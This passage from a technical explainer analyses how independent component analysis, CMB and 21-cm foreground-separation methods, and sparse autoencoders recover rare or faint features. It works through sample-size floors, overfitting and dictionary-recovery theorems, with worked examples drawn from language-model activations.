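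Vio and Andreani (2008), in *A Statistical Analysis of the “Internal Linear Combination” Method*, show that without noise, ILC is exact if the covariance is known and there are at least as many channels as sources. With fewer channels, an error generally remains even when the covariance is known perfectly. In their example, two channels contain the CMB signal s and two foregrounds f₁ and f₂, all uncorrelated and with equal variance:

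x₁ = s + 2f₁ + 3f₂
x₂ = s + 2.5f₁ + 3.5f₂

The ILC weights are 6 and −5, and the output is s − 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂. The contamination has half the variance of the signal. (Vio and Andreani print errors of −0.33, −0.33 and 0.33 for the three sources, but these figures omit the normalising factor in their own formula.)

*CMB anisotropy power spectrum using linear combinations of WMAP maps* (2007) finds that omitted foregrounds also add power to the recovered power spectrum when the foregrounds need more templates than there are maps. A template is a fixed spatial pattern that enters every map at some strength, and a foreground whose frequency spectrum varies across the sky needs several.

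Language models with more features than dimensions are in the same position, and faint features suffer most from whatever their read directions cannot cancel.

Dependence causes a different error. Suppose two noise-free sources s₁ and s₂ have unit variance and correlation r, and ICA returns

y₁ = s₁ + βs₂
y₂ = αs₁ + s₂

with small α and β. Whitening forces y₁ and y₂ to be uncorrelated. Ignoring products of small terms, their covariance is α + β + r, so

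α + β = −r.

At least one output must therefore contain some of the other source, however good the contrast function is. We can find the write directions by solving for the sources, which gives s₁ ≈ y₁ − βy₂ and s₂ ≈ y₂ − αy₁, and substituting these into x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂:

x ≈ y₁(a₁ − αa₂) + y₂(a₂ − βa₁).

If s₂ is the weak source, its score contains a fraction α of the strong source, whatever their relative strengths. Its write direction contains −βa₁, so the relative error in that direction is |β| times the strength ratio |a₁|/|a₂|, which is large because a₁ is much longer than a₂.

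Even a small real correlation between the sources can badly distort the estimated write direction. With a strength ratio of 100 and a correlation of 0.01, ICA could recover the weak source's score perfectly (α = 0 and β = −0.01), but its estimated write direction would be a₂ + 0.01a₁. These two terms have equal length, so if a₁ and a₂ are orthogonal, the estimate is off by 45 degrees, and more data will not correct it.

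### Chance correlation in a finite sample

Independent sources are almost never exactly uncorrelated in a finite sample. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, with zero mean and unit variance, the average of their product over n independent samples has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The derivation above still holds if r is this sample correlation, because FastICA whitens with the sample covariance.

The sample correlation limits only the sum α + β. How it divides between them depends on the contrast function, and estimating the rotation usually adds sampling error that also scales as 1/√n. For two Laplacian sources, the theoretical bound that Loesch and Yang quote puts the typical size of α and β at no less than about 0.8/√n. A reasonable rule of thumb is therefore an error of about 1/√n in the score and about (strength ratio)/√n in the write direction. For a source 100 times weaker than its neighbour,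 this gives:

| Samples n | Strong source in the weak source's score | Error in the weak source's write direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 84 degrees |
| 10,000 | 1% | 45 degrees |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 6 degrees |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.6 degrees |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. If the sample correlation were 0.01 and split evenly between α and β, with no other sampling error, the score would be 0.5% off and the direction about 27 degrees off. The angles are also calculated as if a₁ and a₂ were orthogonal. The calculation leaves out noise and treats the samples as independent. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so the effective n is smaller than the token count.

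By contrast, the strong source's write direction has only a small error, −αa₂, because a₂ is short. When the strength ratio is 100 and n is 10,000, the estimate is off by about one part in 10,000.

With many background directions, the errors in the write direction accumulate. Feature A has a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth that of each of the 767 background directions. Even if we knew which of the million tokens A was active on, averaging those tokens to estimate its write direction would give a relative error of about √767 × 10/√1,000,000 = 0.28, or an angle of about 15 degrees. B has the same energy as A, so its error is the same. C is ten times weaker than A and B, and its estimated direction would be about 70 degrees off.

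An accurate score is enough to find the tokens on which a feature is active, but removing the feature from the model's activations or adding it requires the write direction. If that direction is 45 degrees off, an edit meant for the weak feature moves the activation equally far along the strong one. Liu and Han compute write directions as the pseudoinverse of the read directions, which does not avoid this problem because the pseudoinverse turns the small β into a large error.

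### What the microwave background loses to chance correlation

The ILC method has the same problem, even though it starts with the correct write direction. Because it minimises variance, it cancels any part of the signal that happens to correlate with the foregrounds or the noise. *Extended Anomalous Foreground Emission in the WMAP 3-Year Data* (2007) gives the contamination coefficient for a single foreground as −σ_cf/σ_f², where σ_cf is the sample covariance of the CMB with the foreground and σ_f² is the foreground's variance. Multiplying this coefficient by the foreground's standard deviation gives the contamination in the map, −r times the standard deviation of the CMB, where r is the sample correlation. As in the two-source derivation, the error in the score depends on r but not on the strength of the foreground.

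Delabrouille, Cardoso and colleagues (2008), in *A full sky, low foreground, high resolution CMB map from WMAP*, calculate the average loss. They combined maps from the five frequency bands of the WMAP satellite with one infrared map, working separately on different regions of the sky and different angular scales. For m maps and N independent coefficients, the average product of the recovery error and the true CMB is

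−(m − 1)σ²/N,

where σ² is the variance of the CMB. With six maps and 1,024 coefficients, the loss is about half a percent.

The formula also has a geometric explanation. The true CMB is a vector with N coordinates, one for each coefficient. ILC has m weights, but they must sum to 1, so only m − 1 of them are free. Minimising the variance uses this freedom to set the result to zero along m − 1 directions in the N-dimensional space, which removes any part of the CMB along those directions. Neighbouring coefficients overlap, which lowers the effective N, so more of the CMB is lost.

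The map always loses variance, so analysts can estimate the average loss and correct the power spectrum. They can't subtract the contamination from a particular map because, according to *Extended Anomalous Foreground Emission in the WMAP 3-Year Data*, its sign is as likely to be positive as negative. Vio and Andreani therefore object to calling ILC unbiased just because its errors average to zero over hypothetical skies. There is only one galactic foreground, and observing it again gives the same pattern.

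### Foreground removal in 21-cm maps

Cosmologists want to map matter across the universe using the 21 cm radio waves that neutral hydrogen emits. Foreground emission can have ten million to a hundred million times as much power. The usual approach, described in *Foreground Removal using FastICA* (2012), fits independent components to the foregrounds and subtracts them. The hydrogen signal stays in the remainder with the noise and any fitting errors, rather than being recovered as a component.

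Carucci, Irfan and Bobin (2020), in *Recovery of 21 cm intensity maps with sparse component separation*, tested this approach on a simulated sky for which they knew the true signal. The simulation covered 400 MHz of bandwidth in 200 channels and included emission from our galaxy and other radio sources, blurring by the telescope, and instrument noise. They compared FastICA with generalised morphological component analysis (GMCA), which looks for components that have only a few large coefficients in a wavelet basis. Wavelets are localised wave patterns of different sizes that describe galactic emission compactly.

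Carucci and colleagues measured the fractional difference between the power in the cleaned maps and the true power of signal plus noise. Across the sky, GMCA with three components lost about 2% of the power at large angular scales and 0.5% at small ones. FastICA with four components lost about 3% at large scales but left 12% too much power at small ones. Along the line of sight, GMCA's error was a few percent, while FastICA needed five components to bring its error to a uniform 30% across scales. When they deleted 40% of the channels to imitate radio interference, GMCA's line-of-sight error stayed below 5% and FastICA's was about 35%.

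To trace these errors, they applied the estimated subtraction separately to the simulated foregrounds and the simulated signal. With only two components, GMCA left enough foreground to dominate the recovered map at large angular scales. Each extra component removed more foreground but also more signal.

The fraction of dimensions removed explains much of the lost signal. The hydrogen signal is almost uncorrelated between channels, so removing k of N dimensions should remove about k/N of its power. Removing three components from 200 channels would remove 1.5%, close to GMCA's loss at large scales. Removing five from 40 channels would remove 12.5%, and Carucci and colleagues report losses of up to 12%. They later added polarised emission that leaks into the measurement and varies irregularly with frequency. GMCA then needed 14 components in 200 channels, which should remove 7% of the power,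 and they found a loss of about 7%. Adding channels would reduce this loss, but observing more sky would not.

The comparison is weaker evidence for sparsity over independence than it first appears, because rotating components within the space they span doesn't change the result of subtracting them. FastICA normally projects the data onto the largest principal components and then rotates them, so its cleaned map is the same as one from PCA with the same number of components. FastICA and GMCA therefore differ because they remove different spaces. The number of components also matters, since GMCA's line-of-sight error rose to about 35% when it used more than three.

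*21cm foregrounds and polarisation leakage* (Cunnington, Irfan and colleagues, 2020) found much smaller differences between methods. PCA, FastICA and GMCA gave nearly equivalent results in simulations of two regions of about 3,000 square degrees with several levels of polarisation leakage. In some cases, removing many components severely reduced the hydrogen signal while the remaining foregrounds still dominated the map.

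Real observations also show limits that the two methods share. Hothi, Chapman and colleagues applied FastICA and GMCA to ten nights of data from the LOFAR radio telescope in *Comparing Foreground Removal Techniques for Recovery of the LOFAR-EoR 21cm Power Spectrum* (2020). At one large spatial scale, both methods reproduced an upper limit on the hydrogen signal from an earlier analysis that used Gaussian process regression. At smaller scales, both left more power than the noise could explain, and no single instrumental effect accounted for the excess in simulations. Hothi and colleagues recommend Gaussian process regression, which models the expected covariance of the hydrogen signal so that the foreground fit does not absorb the signal.

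## How much data a rare source needs

In principle, rarity helps independent component analysis (ICA), because an on/off source with prevalence p has, on its own, an excess kurtosis near 1/p. But nearly all of that kurtosis comes from the tokens on which the source is active, and a sample of n tokens contains only about np of them. With p = 0.0001, a sample of 10,000 tokens contains one active token on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. With k active tokens, chance variation in their number makes the kurtosis estimate uncertain by a fraction of about 1/√k, or about 10% for feature A, which has 100 active tokens.

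In the running example, the background reduces a feature's excess kurtosis to about pa⁴. ICA can find the feature only if this value exceeds the kurtosis that arises by chance in other directions, which can be large because ICA searches every direction.

### A component made from one token

Suppose the data are pure Gaussian noise with unit variance in each of d dimensions. Take one token's vector and project all the data onto its direction. That token's own projection is its length, about √d, while the other projections behave like ordinary standard Gaussian values. The average fourth power is then about 3 + d²/n. The variance barely changes if n is much larger than d, so

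sample excess kurtosis ≈ d²/n,

even though the data contain no source. For 768 dimensions and a million tokens, this is 0.59.

If the direction is the average of k unrelated token vectors instead of a single one, each of them projects to about √(d/k), and the excess kurtosis falls to d²/(kn). Vectors also differ in length. The longest of a million Gaussian vectors has a squared length of about 970, compared with an average of 768, which raises the highest single-token excess kurtosis to about 0.94.

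Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) prove in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* that one observation can distort the sample kurtosis at this rate. In their simulation with 256 dimensions, the sample kurtosis along the direction of the largest observation was 88, although the true value was 0.

Feature A, with an excess kurtosis of about 1, just clears this floor at a million tokens. B and C are far below it. Setting d²/n equal to pa⁴ gives the number of tokens at which the floor drops to each feature's level:

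| Feature | Excess kurtosis in the data | Tokens needed, d²/(pa⁴) | Active tokens among them, d²/a⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rare but strong | 1 | 590,000 | 59 |
| B: more common, faint | 0.01 | 59 million | 590,000 |
| C: rare and faint | 0.0001 | 5.9 billion | 590,000 |

The number of active tokens needed depends only on amplitude, and halving the amplitude multiplies that number by 16. At a fixed amplitude, a rarer source therefore needs more tokens in total. C has the same amplitude as B but is a hundred times rarer, so it needs a hundred times as many. At a fixed energy, a rarer source needs fewer tokens in total because its energy is concentrated in fewer, larger events. This is why A, which has the same energy as B, needs only a hundredth as many.

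This is an order-of-magnitude argument. A source below the floor may still produce a local peak in kurtosis, but an algorithm that looks for the highest peaks will select false ones over it.

The estimates for B and C are also too low, because many tokens together can slightly raise a direction's kurtosis by chance. Grozavescu and Girolami searched pure noise for the direction with the lowest kurtosis and found values of about −6.36√(d/n). If chance raises kurtosis as much as it lowers it, this diffuse effect exceeds the single-token effect beyond about 11 million tokens, and B would need about 310 million tokens and C about 3 trillion. These figures are extrapolations, because the simulations used at most 252 dimensions.

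### Overfitting in practice and in theory

People who use ICA on brain recordings call this problem overlearning. Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, warn that with too few samples or a lot of noise, the algorithm produces components that are quiet except for one sharp spike. A direction aimed at a single data point looks the same when plotted over time.

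Särelä and Vigário consider a second form of overlearning more serious, in which the false components are broad bumps. It occurs when the power spectrum follows a 1/f curve, so that slow fluctuations dominate. They show both forms in artificial signals and in magnetoencephalograms, which record the brain's magnetic field, and argue that the bumps cannot be fixed within the strict ICA model. Overlearning was still a practical concern fifteen years later, when *Suppression of overlearning in independent component analysis* (Sebek, Bortel and Sovka, 2018) proposed a way to suppress it in electroencephalograms (EEG), which record electrical activity at the scalp.

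The floor calculation suggests why bumps are worse. If L samples share nearly the same vector, a direction aimed at one of them captures all of them, and the excess kurtosis rises to Ld²/n. Repeated text can have the same effect. If 50 documents open with the same copyright notice, the model computes the same vectors for it each time, and a direction aimed at one token of the notice has an excess kurtosis of nearly 30, which would rank it well above A.

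Statisticians call the general problem projection pursuit, the search for directions along which data look interesting. In *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) analysed pure Gaussian data with n samples and p variables (p here is the number of dimensions, not a prevalence). If p grows much faster than n, then for any distribution, some projection of the noise approximates it. If p and n grow in proportion, projections can approximate only some non-Gaussian distributions. If n grows much faster than p, all projections look Gaussian.

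The first result is easiest to understand when there are at least as many dimensions as data points. We can then choose the value that each point should project to and solve linear equations for the direction. Grozavescu and Girolami use this to construct a direction in pure noise along which half the points sit at one value and half at another, which gives the lowest possible excess kurtosis, −2.

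Ordinary algorithms can also find some of these false patterns. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) characterises exactly which distributions a broad class of algorithms, including many gradient-based ones, can produce from Gaussian noise when the numbers of dimensions and samples grow in proportion. Other patterns may exist in the noise but be too hard for these algorithms to find.

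With 768 dimensions and a million tokens, we are close to the regime where all projections look Gaussian. The floor of 0.59 is consistent with this because Bickel and colleagues compare distributions by the share of points below each value. One token in a million changes those shares by at most a millionth, but it can dominate a projection's fourth moment. A's hundred active tokens change the shares by only about 0.0001, so a projection can look almost perfectly Gaussian by this measure and still contain A.

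Using fewer dimensions lowers the floor quickly. With 100 dimensions and a million tokens, it is 0.01. But keeping only the largest principal components may delete a weak source. Artoni, Delorme and Makeig (2018) also report in *Applying dimension reduction to EEG data by principal component analysis* that this step makes the later ICA decomposition worse.

### How much data FastICA needs to find one direction

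Even when the true direction has the highest kurtosis, an algorithm still has to reach it. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, studied how much data this takes, using a model with a single hidden direction v:

x = S(√β νv + z).

Here z is standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions, ν is +1 or −1 with equal probability, β sets the strength of the signal, and S whitens the data so that variance does not reveal v. Finding v poses the same search problem as finding a rare feature, although this signal is present in every sample and has negative excess kurtosis. The overlap |v · w| measures how closely FastICA's current direction w aligns with v. A random start has an overlap of about 1/√d.

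Ricci and colleagues gave FastICA a new batch of data at each step. With d² samples per batch, the overlap with v stayed near 1/√d. With d^3.2 samples, the overlap rose slowly and fluctuated widely. With d⁴ samples, FastICA found v within a few steps. The results were similar when they reused one dataset at every step.

Their theorem covers the first step from a random start:

| Samples n | Squared overlap after one step |
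|---|---|
| of order d² up to, but not including, d³ | At most of order 1/d, as at the start |
| of order d^(4−δ), with δ above 0 and at most 1 | At most of order 1/d^δ |
| of order d⁴ | Approaches 1 as d grows |

A rough calculation for the kurtosis contrast gives the same power of d. In the FastICA update, the pull towards v is proportional to the cube of the overlap, so at a random start it is about d^(−3/2). The sampling noise in the update has length about √(d/n), so the pull exceeds the noise only when n exceeds d⁴. For 768 dimensions, d² is about 590,000 and d⁴ is about 350 billion. These figures are only a rough guide to sample size because the theorem gives growth rates without constants.

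With unlimited data, FastICA finds v in one step. Ricci and colleagues prove that this depends on the term the update subtracts, which is 3w for the kurtosis contrast. Without the subtraction, the 3w that Gaussian noise alone contributes to the average would be much larger than the small pull towards v.

Other algorithms need less data. In principle, a number of samples proportional to d is enough, but only with an exhaustive search that takes exponential time. Theoretical work that Ricci and colleagues review indicates that efficient algorithms need about d². Three alternatives to a random FastICA start come closer to that limit:

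- Online stochastic gradient descent, which updates w after each new sample, needs about d³ samples, up to logarithmic factors.
- Smoothing the objective reduces this to about d². The algorithm averages the contrast over directions far from w, where the signal is less flat. This works with excess kurtosis as the contrast. With the usual robust contrasts, the requirement stays at about d³.
- Auddy and Yuan's initialisation scheme gives FastICA a start with substantial overlap, also from about d² samples.

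When a rare feature is strong, the algorithm can also start from the vector of a token on which it is active, since that vector already points partly towards the feature. For A, such a vector has an overlap of about 10/√868 = 0.34 with the feature's direction, compared with 0.036 for a random vector, which makes the pull towards A about 800 times stronger. With ten million tokens, the same rough calculation gives an overlap of about 0.66 after one update and above 0.95 after two.

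Only one token in 10,000 is active, but active tokens have longer vectors. Among tokens with a squared length above 868, about one in 140 is active, so a few hundred starts from these tokens should include a good one. This doesn't help with C, whose active tokens have an overlap of only 0.036, no better than a random start.

### Why robust contrasts discount rare events

Ricci and colleagues note that practitioners prefer log-cosh and similar contrasts because kurtosis is more sensitive to outliers. But giving large values less weight also reduces A's influence, and this drawback is severe.

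Log-cosh mostly detects a side effect of whitening. A's activity adds 1% to the variance along its direction, so rescaling to unit variance shrinks the background slightly. This lowers the average log-cosh by about 0.3 times the feature's energy, though the active tokens partly offset the drop. With energy held at 0.01, the net change cannot exceed about 0.003, however rare the feature is, whereas excess kurtosis at the same energy grows as 1/p.

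We can compare the two contrasts by how many standard errors each lies from its Gaussian value in a sample of a million tokens. Along A's direction, the distance is about 200 for excess kurtosis and about 28 for log-cosh. Along the direction of a typical single token, it is about 120 for kurtosis but only 3 for log-cosh, so log-cosh protects against one-token components. But if the formula from Grozavescu and Girolami applies here, the best diffuse false directions reach about 36 with either contrast. A's 200 with kurtosis is well above that, while its 28 with log-cosh is below it.

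Clipping is a better compromise for a feature like A. Grozavescu and Girolami analyse a version of kurtosis that limits each projection to √(8 log n) times a scale that depends on the data. With a scale of 1 and a million tokens, the limit is about 10.5. A's active tokens project to around 10, so most of them are unaffected, while a single background token's projection is cut from 28 to 10.5. The best false direction of this type then has to combine about seven tokens, and its excess kurtosis falls from 0.59 to about 0.08. Clipping at 5 would remove most of A's signal too, so the limit has to allow for the amplitude of the features sought.

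### Telling a real component from a false one

The simplest test is to fix the fitted direction and compute its excess kurtosis on held-out tokens. For a direction in Gaussian noise, the expected value is zero, with a standard error of about √(24/n) for n tokens, or 0.005 for a million. Even among 768 false components, a value above 0.02 would be unusual.

A real component's excess kurtosis should fall on new data but not disappear. The average of A's hundred active tokens, which is about 15 degrees off A's true direction, has an excess kurtosis of about 1.16 in the original sample and about 0.86 on new data. The original figure is higher because the average tilts towards the noise in those hundred tokens. The new data should come from different documents, with duplicates removed, because otherwise the copyright notice from the earlier example would pass this test too.

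This test can reject a false direction but cannot find the true one. Grozavescu and Girolami took data whose signal lay within 16 dimensions and added up to 240 dimensions of noise. As they added noise, an unrestricted search for low kurtosis returned directions nearly perpendicular to the true one. The true direction scored better than these on a large enough validation set, but the search had not found it.

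A stricter test is to refit ICA on a separate sample and look for a matching component, since chance is unlikely to produce the same direction twice. But the second sample has to be large enough for the feature to clear the floor. Splitting a million tokens in half raises the floor in each half to 1.18, so this test could reject A even though it is real.

**Resampling.** Another approach is to refit on many resampled versions of one dataset and check which components recur. *Brains and phantoms* (Ylipaavalniemi, Mattila and colleagues, 2006) mentions a series of tools from research on how consistent components are in brain imaging. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws n tokens with replacement. Any given token is missing from 37% of such samples, so a component that depends on one token often disappears, while A still has about a hundred active tokens.

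The bootstrap also creates duplicates. In a resample of a million tokens, some token will typically appear eight or nine times, which is enough to produce a false component with an excess kurtosis of about 5. Drawing smaller subsets without replacement avoids this but raises the floor. Rerunning FastICA from different random starts on the same tokens is a weaker check, because a false peak in the data is present in every run.

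**Inspecting the events.** We can also delete the token with the largest score and recompute the kurtosis. A one-token component loses nearly all of its excess kurtosis, while A loses about 2%. We can then read the remaining high-scoring tokens in context to check whether they have anything in common and come from many documents. Diffuse false directions can pass the deletion test because they don't depend on any single token, so we still need held-out data.

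### Why these thresholds do not carry over to real activations

FastICA can need far fewer samples on real data than on the planted model. Ricci and colleagues ran it on small patches of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. With 2d samples it made no progress, but with 2d² it found a non-Gaussian direction from the start, far below the d⁴ that the theorem requires. They attribute this to the strong non-Gaussianity of images. Heavy tails alone did not explain it, because FastICA still needed about d⁴ samples when the hidden signal in the planted model had a heavy-tailed Laplace distribution.

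Components of language-model activations can have an excess kurtosis in the hundreds. The pull towards a component is proportional to its excess kurtosis κ, so the rough condition for a random start becomes n > d⁴/κ². For κ = 300, this is about 4 million tokens instead of 350 billion, and the single-token floor is only about 2,000 tokens. Ordinary datasets are large enough to meet both conditions.

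Faint features may be harder to find than the Gaussian calculation suggests. The floor depends on the fourth power of a token's length after whitening, so one token three times as long as the rest raises it by a factor of 81, from 0.59 to nearly 50.

Real background also has excess kurtosis, which more data will not remove. Suppose the background is Gaussian on each token but its variance differs between tokens, with a standard deviation equal to 20% of the mean variance. Every direction then has an excess kurtosis of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, which is twelve times B's contribution and over a thousand times C's. This kurtosis will reappear on any held-out sample, so a nonzero held-out value is not evidence of a feature by itself, and the analyst has to compare each component with other directions in the same data.

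## How a sparse dictionary recovers a rare feature

ICA selects directions for their non-Gaussianity, while training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) selects directions that reduce the error in reconstructing the activations. A rare feature therefore gets a latent only if representing it reduces that error enough.

### The autoencoder step by step

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe the simplest design. For an activation vector x and a dictionary of m latents, it computes

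f = ReLU(W_enc(x − x₀) + b)
x̂ = x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

The encoder subtracts a learned offset x₀, takes the dot product of the result with each latent's encoder direction (a row of W_enc) and adds a bias. The ReLU function replaces negative results with zero, so a latent with a bias of −5 fires only when its reading exceeds 5. The decoder multiplies each coefficient fᵢ by that latent's unit-length direction dᵢ and adds everything up. Training minimises

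‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m),

averaged over the data. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the coefficients. It stands in for the number of active latents, which can't be minimised directly by gradient descent because it changes in jumps.

A TopK SAE drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest coefficients on each input, setting the others to zero. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also describes BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch so that some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU, another common variant, learns a threshold for each latent. Many SAEs also have an auxiliary loss that trains latents that have stopped firing to reconstruct what the other latents miss, because they would otherwise receive no gradient and stay inactive.

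Gradient descent moves a decoder direction dᵢ in proportion to fᵢ(x − x̂). A latent's direction therefore changes only on inputs where the latent fires, and it moves towards the part of those inputs that the dictionary has not yet reconstructed. If a latent fires on the active tokens of feature A from the running example and on little else, its direction approaches the average of those tokens. With a hundred active tokens, that average was about 15 degrees from A's true direction. A billion training tokens contain about 100,000 active ones, which reduces the error to about half a degree.

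By the same arithmetic, a latent would come within about 5 degrees of C's direction after a billion tokens, but only if it could fire on C's active tokens and no others. Even with the correct encoder direction, a latent with a threshold of 1 fires on more than 3,000 background tokens for every active one. In a Gaussian background, tokens with high readings along any direction average to a vector along that same direction, so almost nothing moves a latent near C's direction any closer to it.

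### Why there can be more directions than dimensions

With 768 dimensions and 16,384 latents, rebuilding x exactly means solving 768 equations in 16,384 unknowns. These equations normally have infinitely many solutions, but requiring nearly all the latents to be zero can leave only one.

Suppose three features have directions in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. If only one feature is ever active, every input lies on one of three rays, and we can tell which feature produced it. If two can be active at once, we can't always tell which ones produced an input. For example, the point (2, 1) is 2 units along the first direction plus 1 along the third, but also 1 unit along the first plus √2 along the second.

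Suppose two lists of source values, s and s′, each have at most K nonzero entries and produce the same x. Then A(s − s′) = 0, and s − s′ has at most 2K nonzero entries. If every set of 2K columns of A is linearly independent, s and s′ must be equal, so x has only one solution with at most K nonzero entries. In 768 dimensions, directions in general position meet this condition for up to 384 features active at once, however many features there are in total.

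Real data need more dimensions than this, because nearly dependent columns amplify small errors. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) requires ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries, where γ is a positive constant. An error in x then causes an error at most 1/γ times as large in the coefficients. For fixed K and γ, the number of dimensions needed for random directions to meet this condition grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary size. Going from 16,384 directions to a million raises that number by about 40%.

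A unique solution can still be hard to find. There are about 10⁹⁹ ways to choose 32 latents from 16,384, so an SAE computes one reading per latent instead of trying them all. These readings include some contamination from other active features. A more thorough search can make the dictionary worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next. On artificial data it had the lowest reconstruction error of the designs they tried, but its directions matched the true features poorly. When they packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but the match got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data.

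### When only one dictionary fits

So far we have assumed the directions are known, but an SAE also has to learn them. Exact reconstruction alone doesn't determine them, because any 768 linearly independent directions can reconstruct every vector in 768 dimensions.

Sparsity narrows the choice because it confines the data to particular subspaces. Suppose exactly two features are active on every input. Each input then lies on the plane for its pair of features. The plane for features 1 and 2 crosses the plane for features 1 and 3 along the direction of feature 1. To find that direction this way, we need feature 1 to appear with more than one other feature, and enough inputs on each plane to identify it. Both requirements are harder to meet for a rare feature because it is active on few inputs.

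Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which the dictionary and coefficients are unique up to natural symmetries, and bound the number of samples required. When the conditions hold, any algorithm that reconstructs the data within the sparsity limit must have found the original dictionary. ICA's separability theorem has a similar form, with independence in place of sparsity.

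That kind of result compares dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues allow both to vary. They call the underlying features atoms, and assume that M atoms, with at most K active at once, reproduce every possible input exactly. Their first theorem rules out the following alternatives, apart from reordering the atoms:

- another dictionary with the same M and K;
- any dictionary that never needs more than K − 1 directions on an input;
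- a dictionary with fewer than M directions that always needs fewer than 2K of them.

So dropping even one direction doubles the number needed on some input. The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries, which can always contain spare directions.

The theorem assumes that every set of K atoms occurs among the possible inputs, with amplitudes that vary enough to fill out the space those atoms span. This is a strong assumption, because for 16,384 atoms and K = 32 there are again about 10⁹⁹ sets, many of which would combine properties that exclude each other. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which no trained SAE achieves. It is therefore better evidence that sparse descriptions are unique in principle than that a particular SAE has found the right one.

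### What a latent is worth

A trained dictionary usually has too few latents to represent every feature, so it leaves some out. If it omits an on/off feature whose direction the other latents cannot cover, the squared error rises by about a² on each token where the feature is active. Averaged over all tokens, the increase is pa², the feature's energy. A latent for A therefore reduces reconstruction error by as much as one for B, and a latent for C reduces it by a hundredth as much.

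The L1 sparsity penalty breaks the tie. If a latent represents a feature of amplitude a with coefficient f, the loss on an active token is (a − f)² + λf. When a is above λ/2, this loss is lowest at f = a − λ/2, so the penalty shrinks the coefficient by λ/2. Compared with omitting the feature, including it then lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)² per active token, but there is no reduction if a is below λ/2.

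| Feature | Saving without a penalty | Saving with λ = 1 | Saving with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rare but strong | 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.0081 |
| B: more common, faint | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| C: rare and faint | 0.0001 | 0.000025 | 0 |

These figures leave out the background, but they show that the penalty sets a minimum amplitude for representing a feature and no minimum prevalence. A feature that is too faint each time it occurs is not worth representing, however often it occurs.

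TopK has a similar effect because it keeps only the k largest readings. Suppose k = 32 and the dictionary has 16,384 latents with equal biases, most of them pointing in random directions. In the running example, background alone raises the 32nd largest reading to about 2.9. A latent for A reads about 10 on A's active tokens, so it easily ranks in the top 32. A perfectly aligned latent for B or C reads 1, give or take 1, and ranks in the top 32 on only about 3% of the feature's active tokens.

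Makelov and colleagues found that amplitude has a strong effect inside GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One attention head (L10H0) represents both the repeated name, John, and the name to be predicted, Mary, in the same activation. Deleting either representation changes the model's preference between the two names by about the same amount. The vectors for the name to be predicted are slightly longer on average.

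The SAEs mostly learned the longer vectors. Makelov and colleagues counted a name as found if some latent had an F1 score of at least 0.5 for it. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if the latent fires on most of the right inputs and few others.) In the most successful setting, the SAE learned latents for 85% of names to be predicted and 10% of repeated names. Changing the dictionary size, the penalty and the length of training didn't remove the gap. When the researchers subtracted part of the longer vectors from the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names, which is good evidence that relative magnitude was a cause.

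They then built a toy model to isolate the effect of magnitude. Each artificial activation was the sum of two random vectors, one from each of two groups that differed only in average length. SAEs easily learned a latent with an F1 score of at least 0.9 for each vector in the longer group, but had more trouble with the shorter group. This difference shrank at lower F1 thresholds and eventually disappeared, so the SAEs often had a rough detector for a fainter feature but not a clean one.

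Energy alone can't explain the result in GPT-2. The names needed about 430 latents in total, and the largest dictionaries had 8,192, so there were enough for both groups. A modest difference in magnitude seems to influence which solution training reaches even when latents aren't scarce.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues' second theorem gives a sufficient condition for a dictionary that is too small to recover an atom anyway. Let pᵢ be the prevalence of atom i, and let T(m) be the total prevalence of all the atoms beyond the m most prevalent. They call T(m) the tail mass. A dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

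pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or on the number of atoms. Recovery means that some decoder direction has a cosine with the atom's direction above a chosen level, such as 0.9, and that the F1 score of some latent for the atom's activity is also above that level. A stricter level requires a larger C.

The best dictionary of size m has an error at most proportional to the tail mass T(m), because a dictionary could devote its latents to the m most prevalent atoms and make errors only on the rest. The theorem considers dictionaries whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, so their error is also at most proportional to T(m). A dictionary that missed atom i would make a substantial error whenever the atom was active, which would add an average error proportional to pᵢ. If pᵢ is many times T(m), that dictionary's loss can't be within the constant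 factor.

The hard part of the proof is showing that other latents can't replace the missing atom. Peng and colleagues prove that if a dictionary accurately reconstructs the inputs made from one set of K atoms, then some set of K latents must span almost the same space as those atoms. Comparing overlapping sets of atoms then isolates individual directions, much as the crossing planes did above. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems, reviewed the proofs, and published versions for Lean, a system that checks proofs mechanically.

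How much the theorem guarantees depends on how quickly prevalence falls. Suppose the i-th most prevalent atom has prevalence proportional to 1/i², with no end to the list. The tail mass beyond m is then proportional to 1/m. With C = 1, the condition becomes 1/i² ≥ 1/m, or i ≤ √m. A dictionary with 16,384 latents is guaranteed to recover the 128 most prevalent atoms, less than 1% of its size. Other exponents give:

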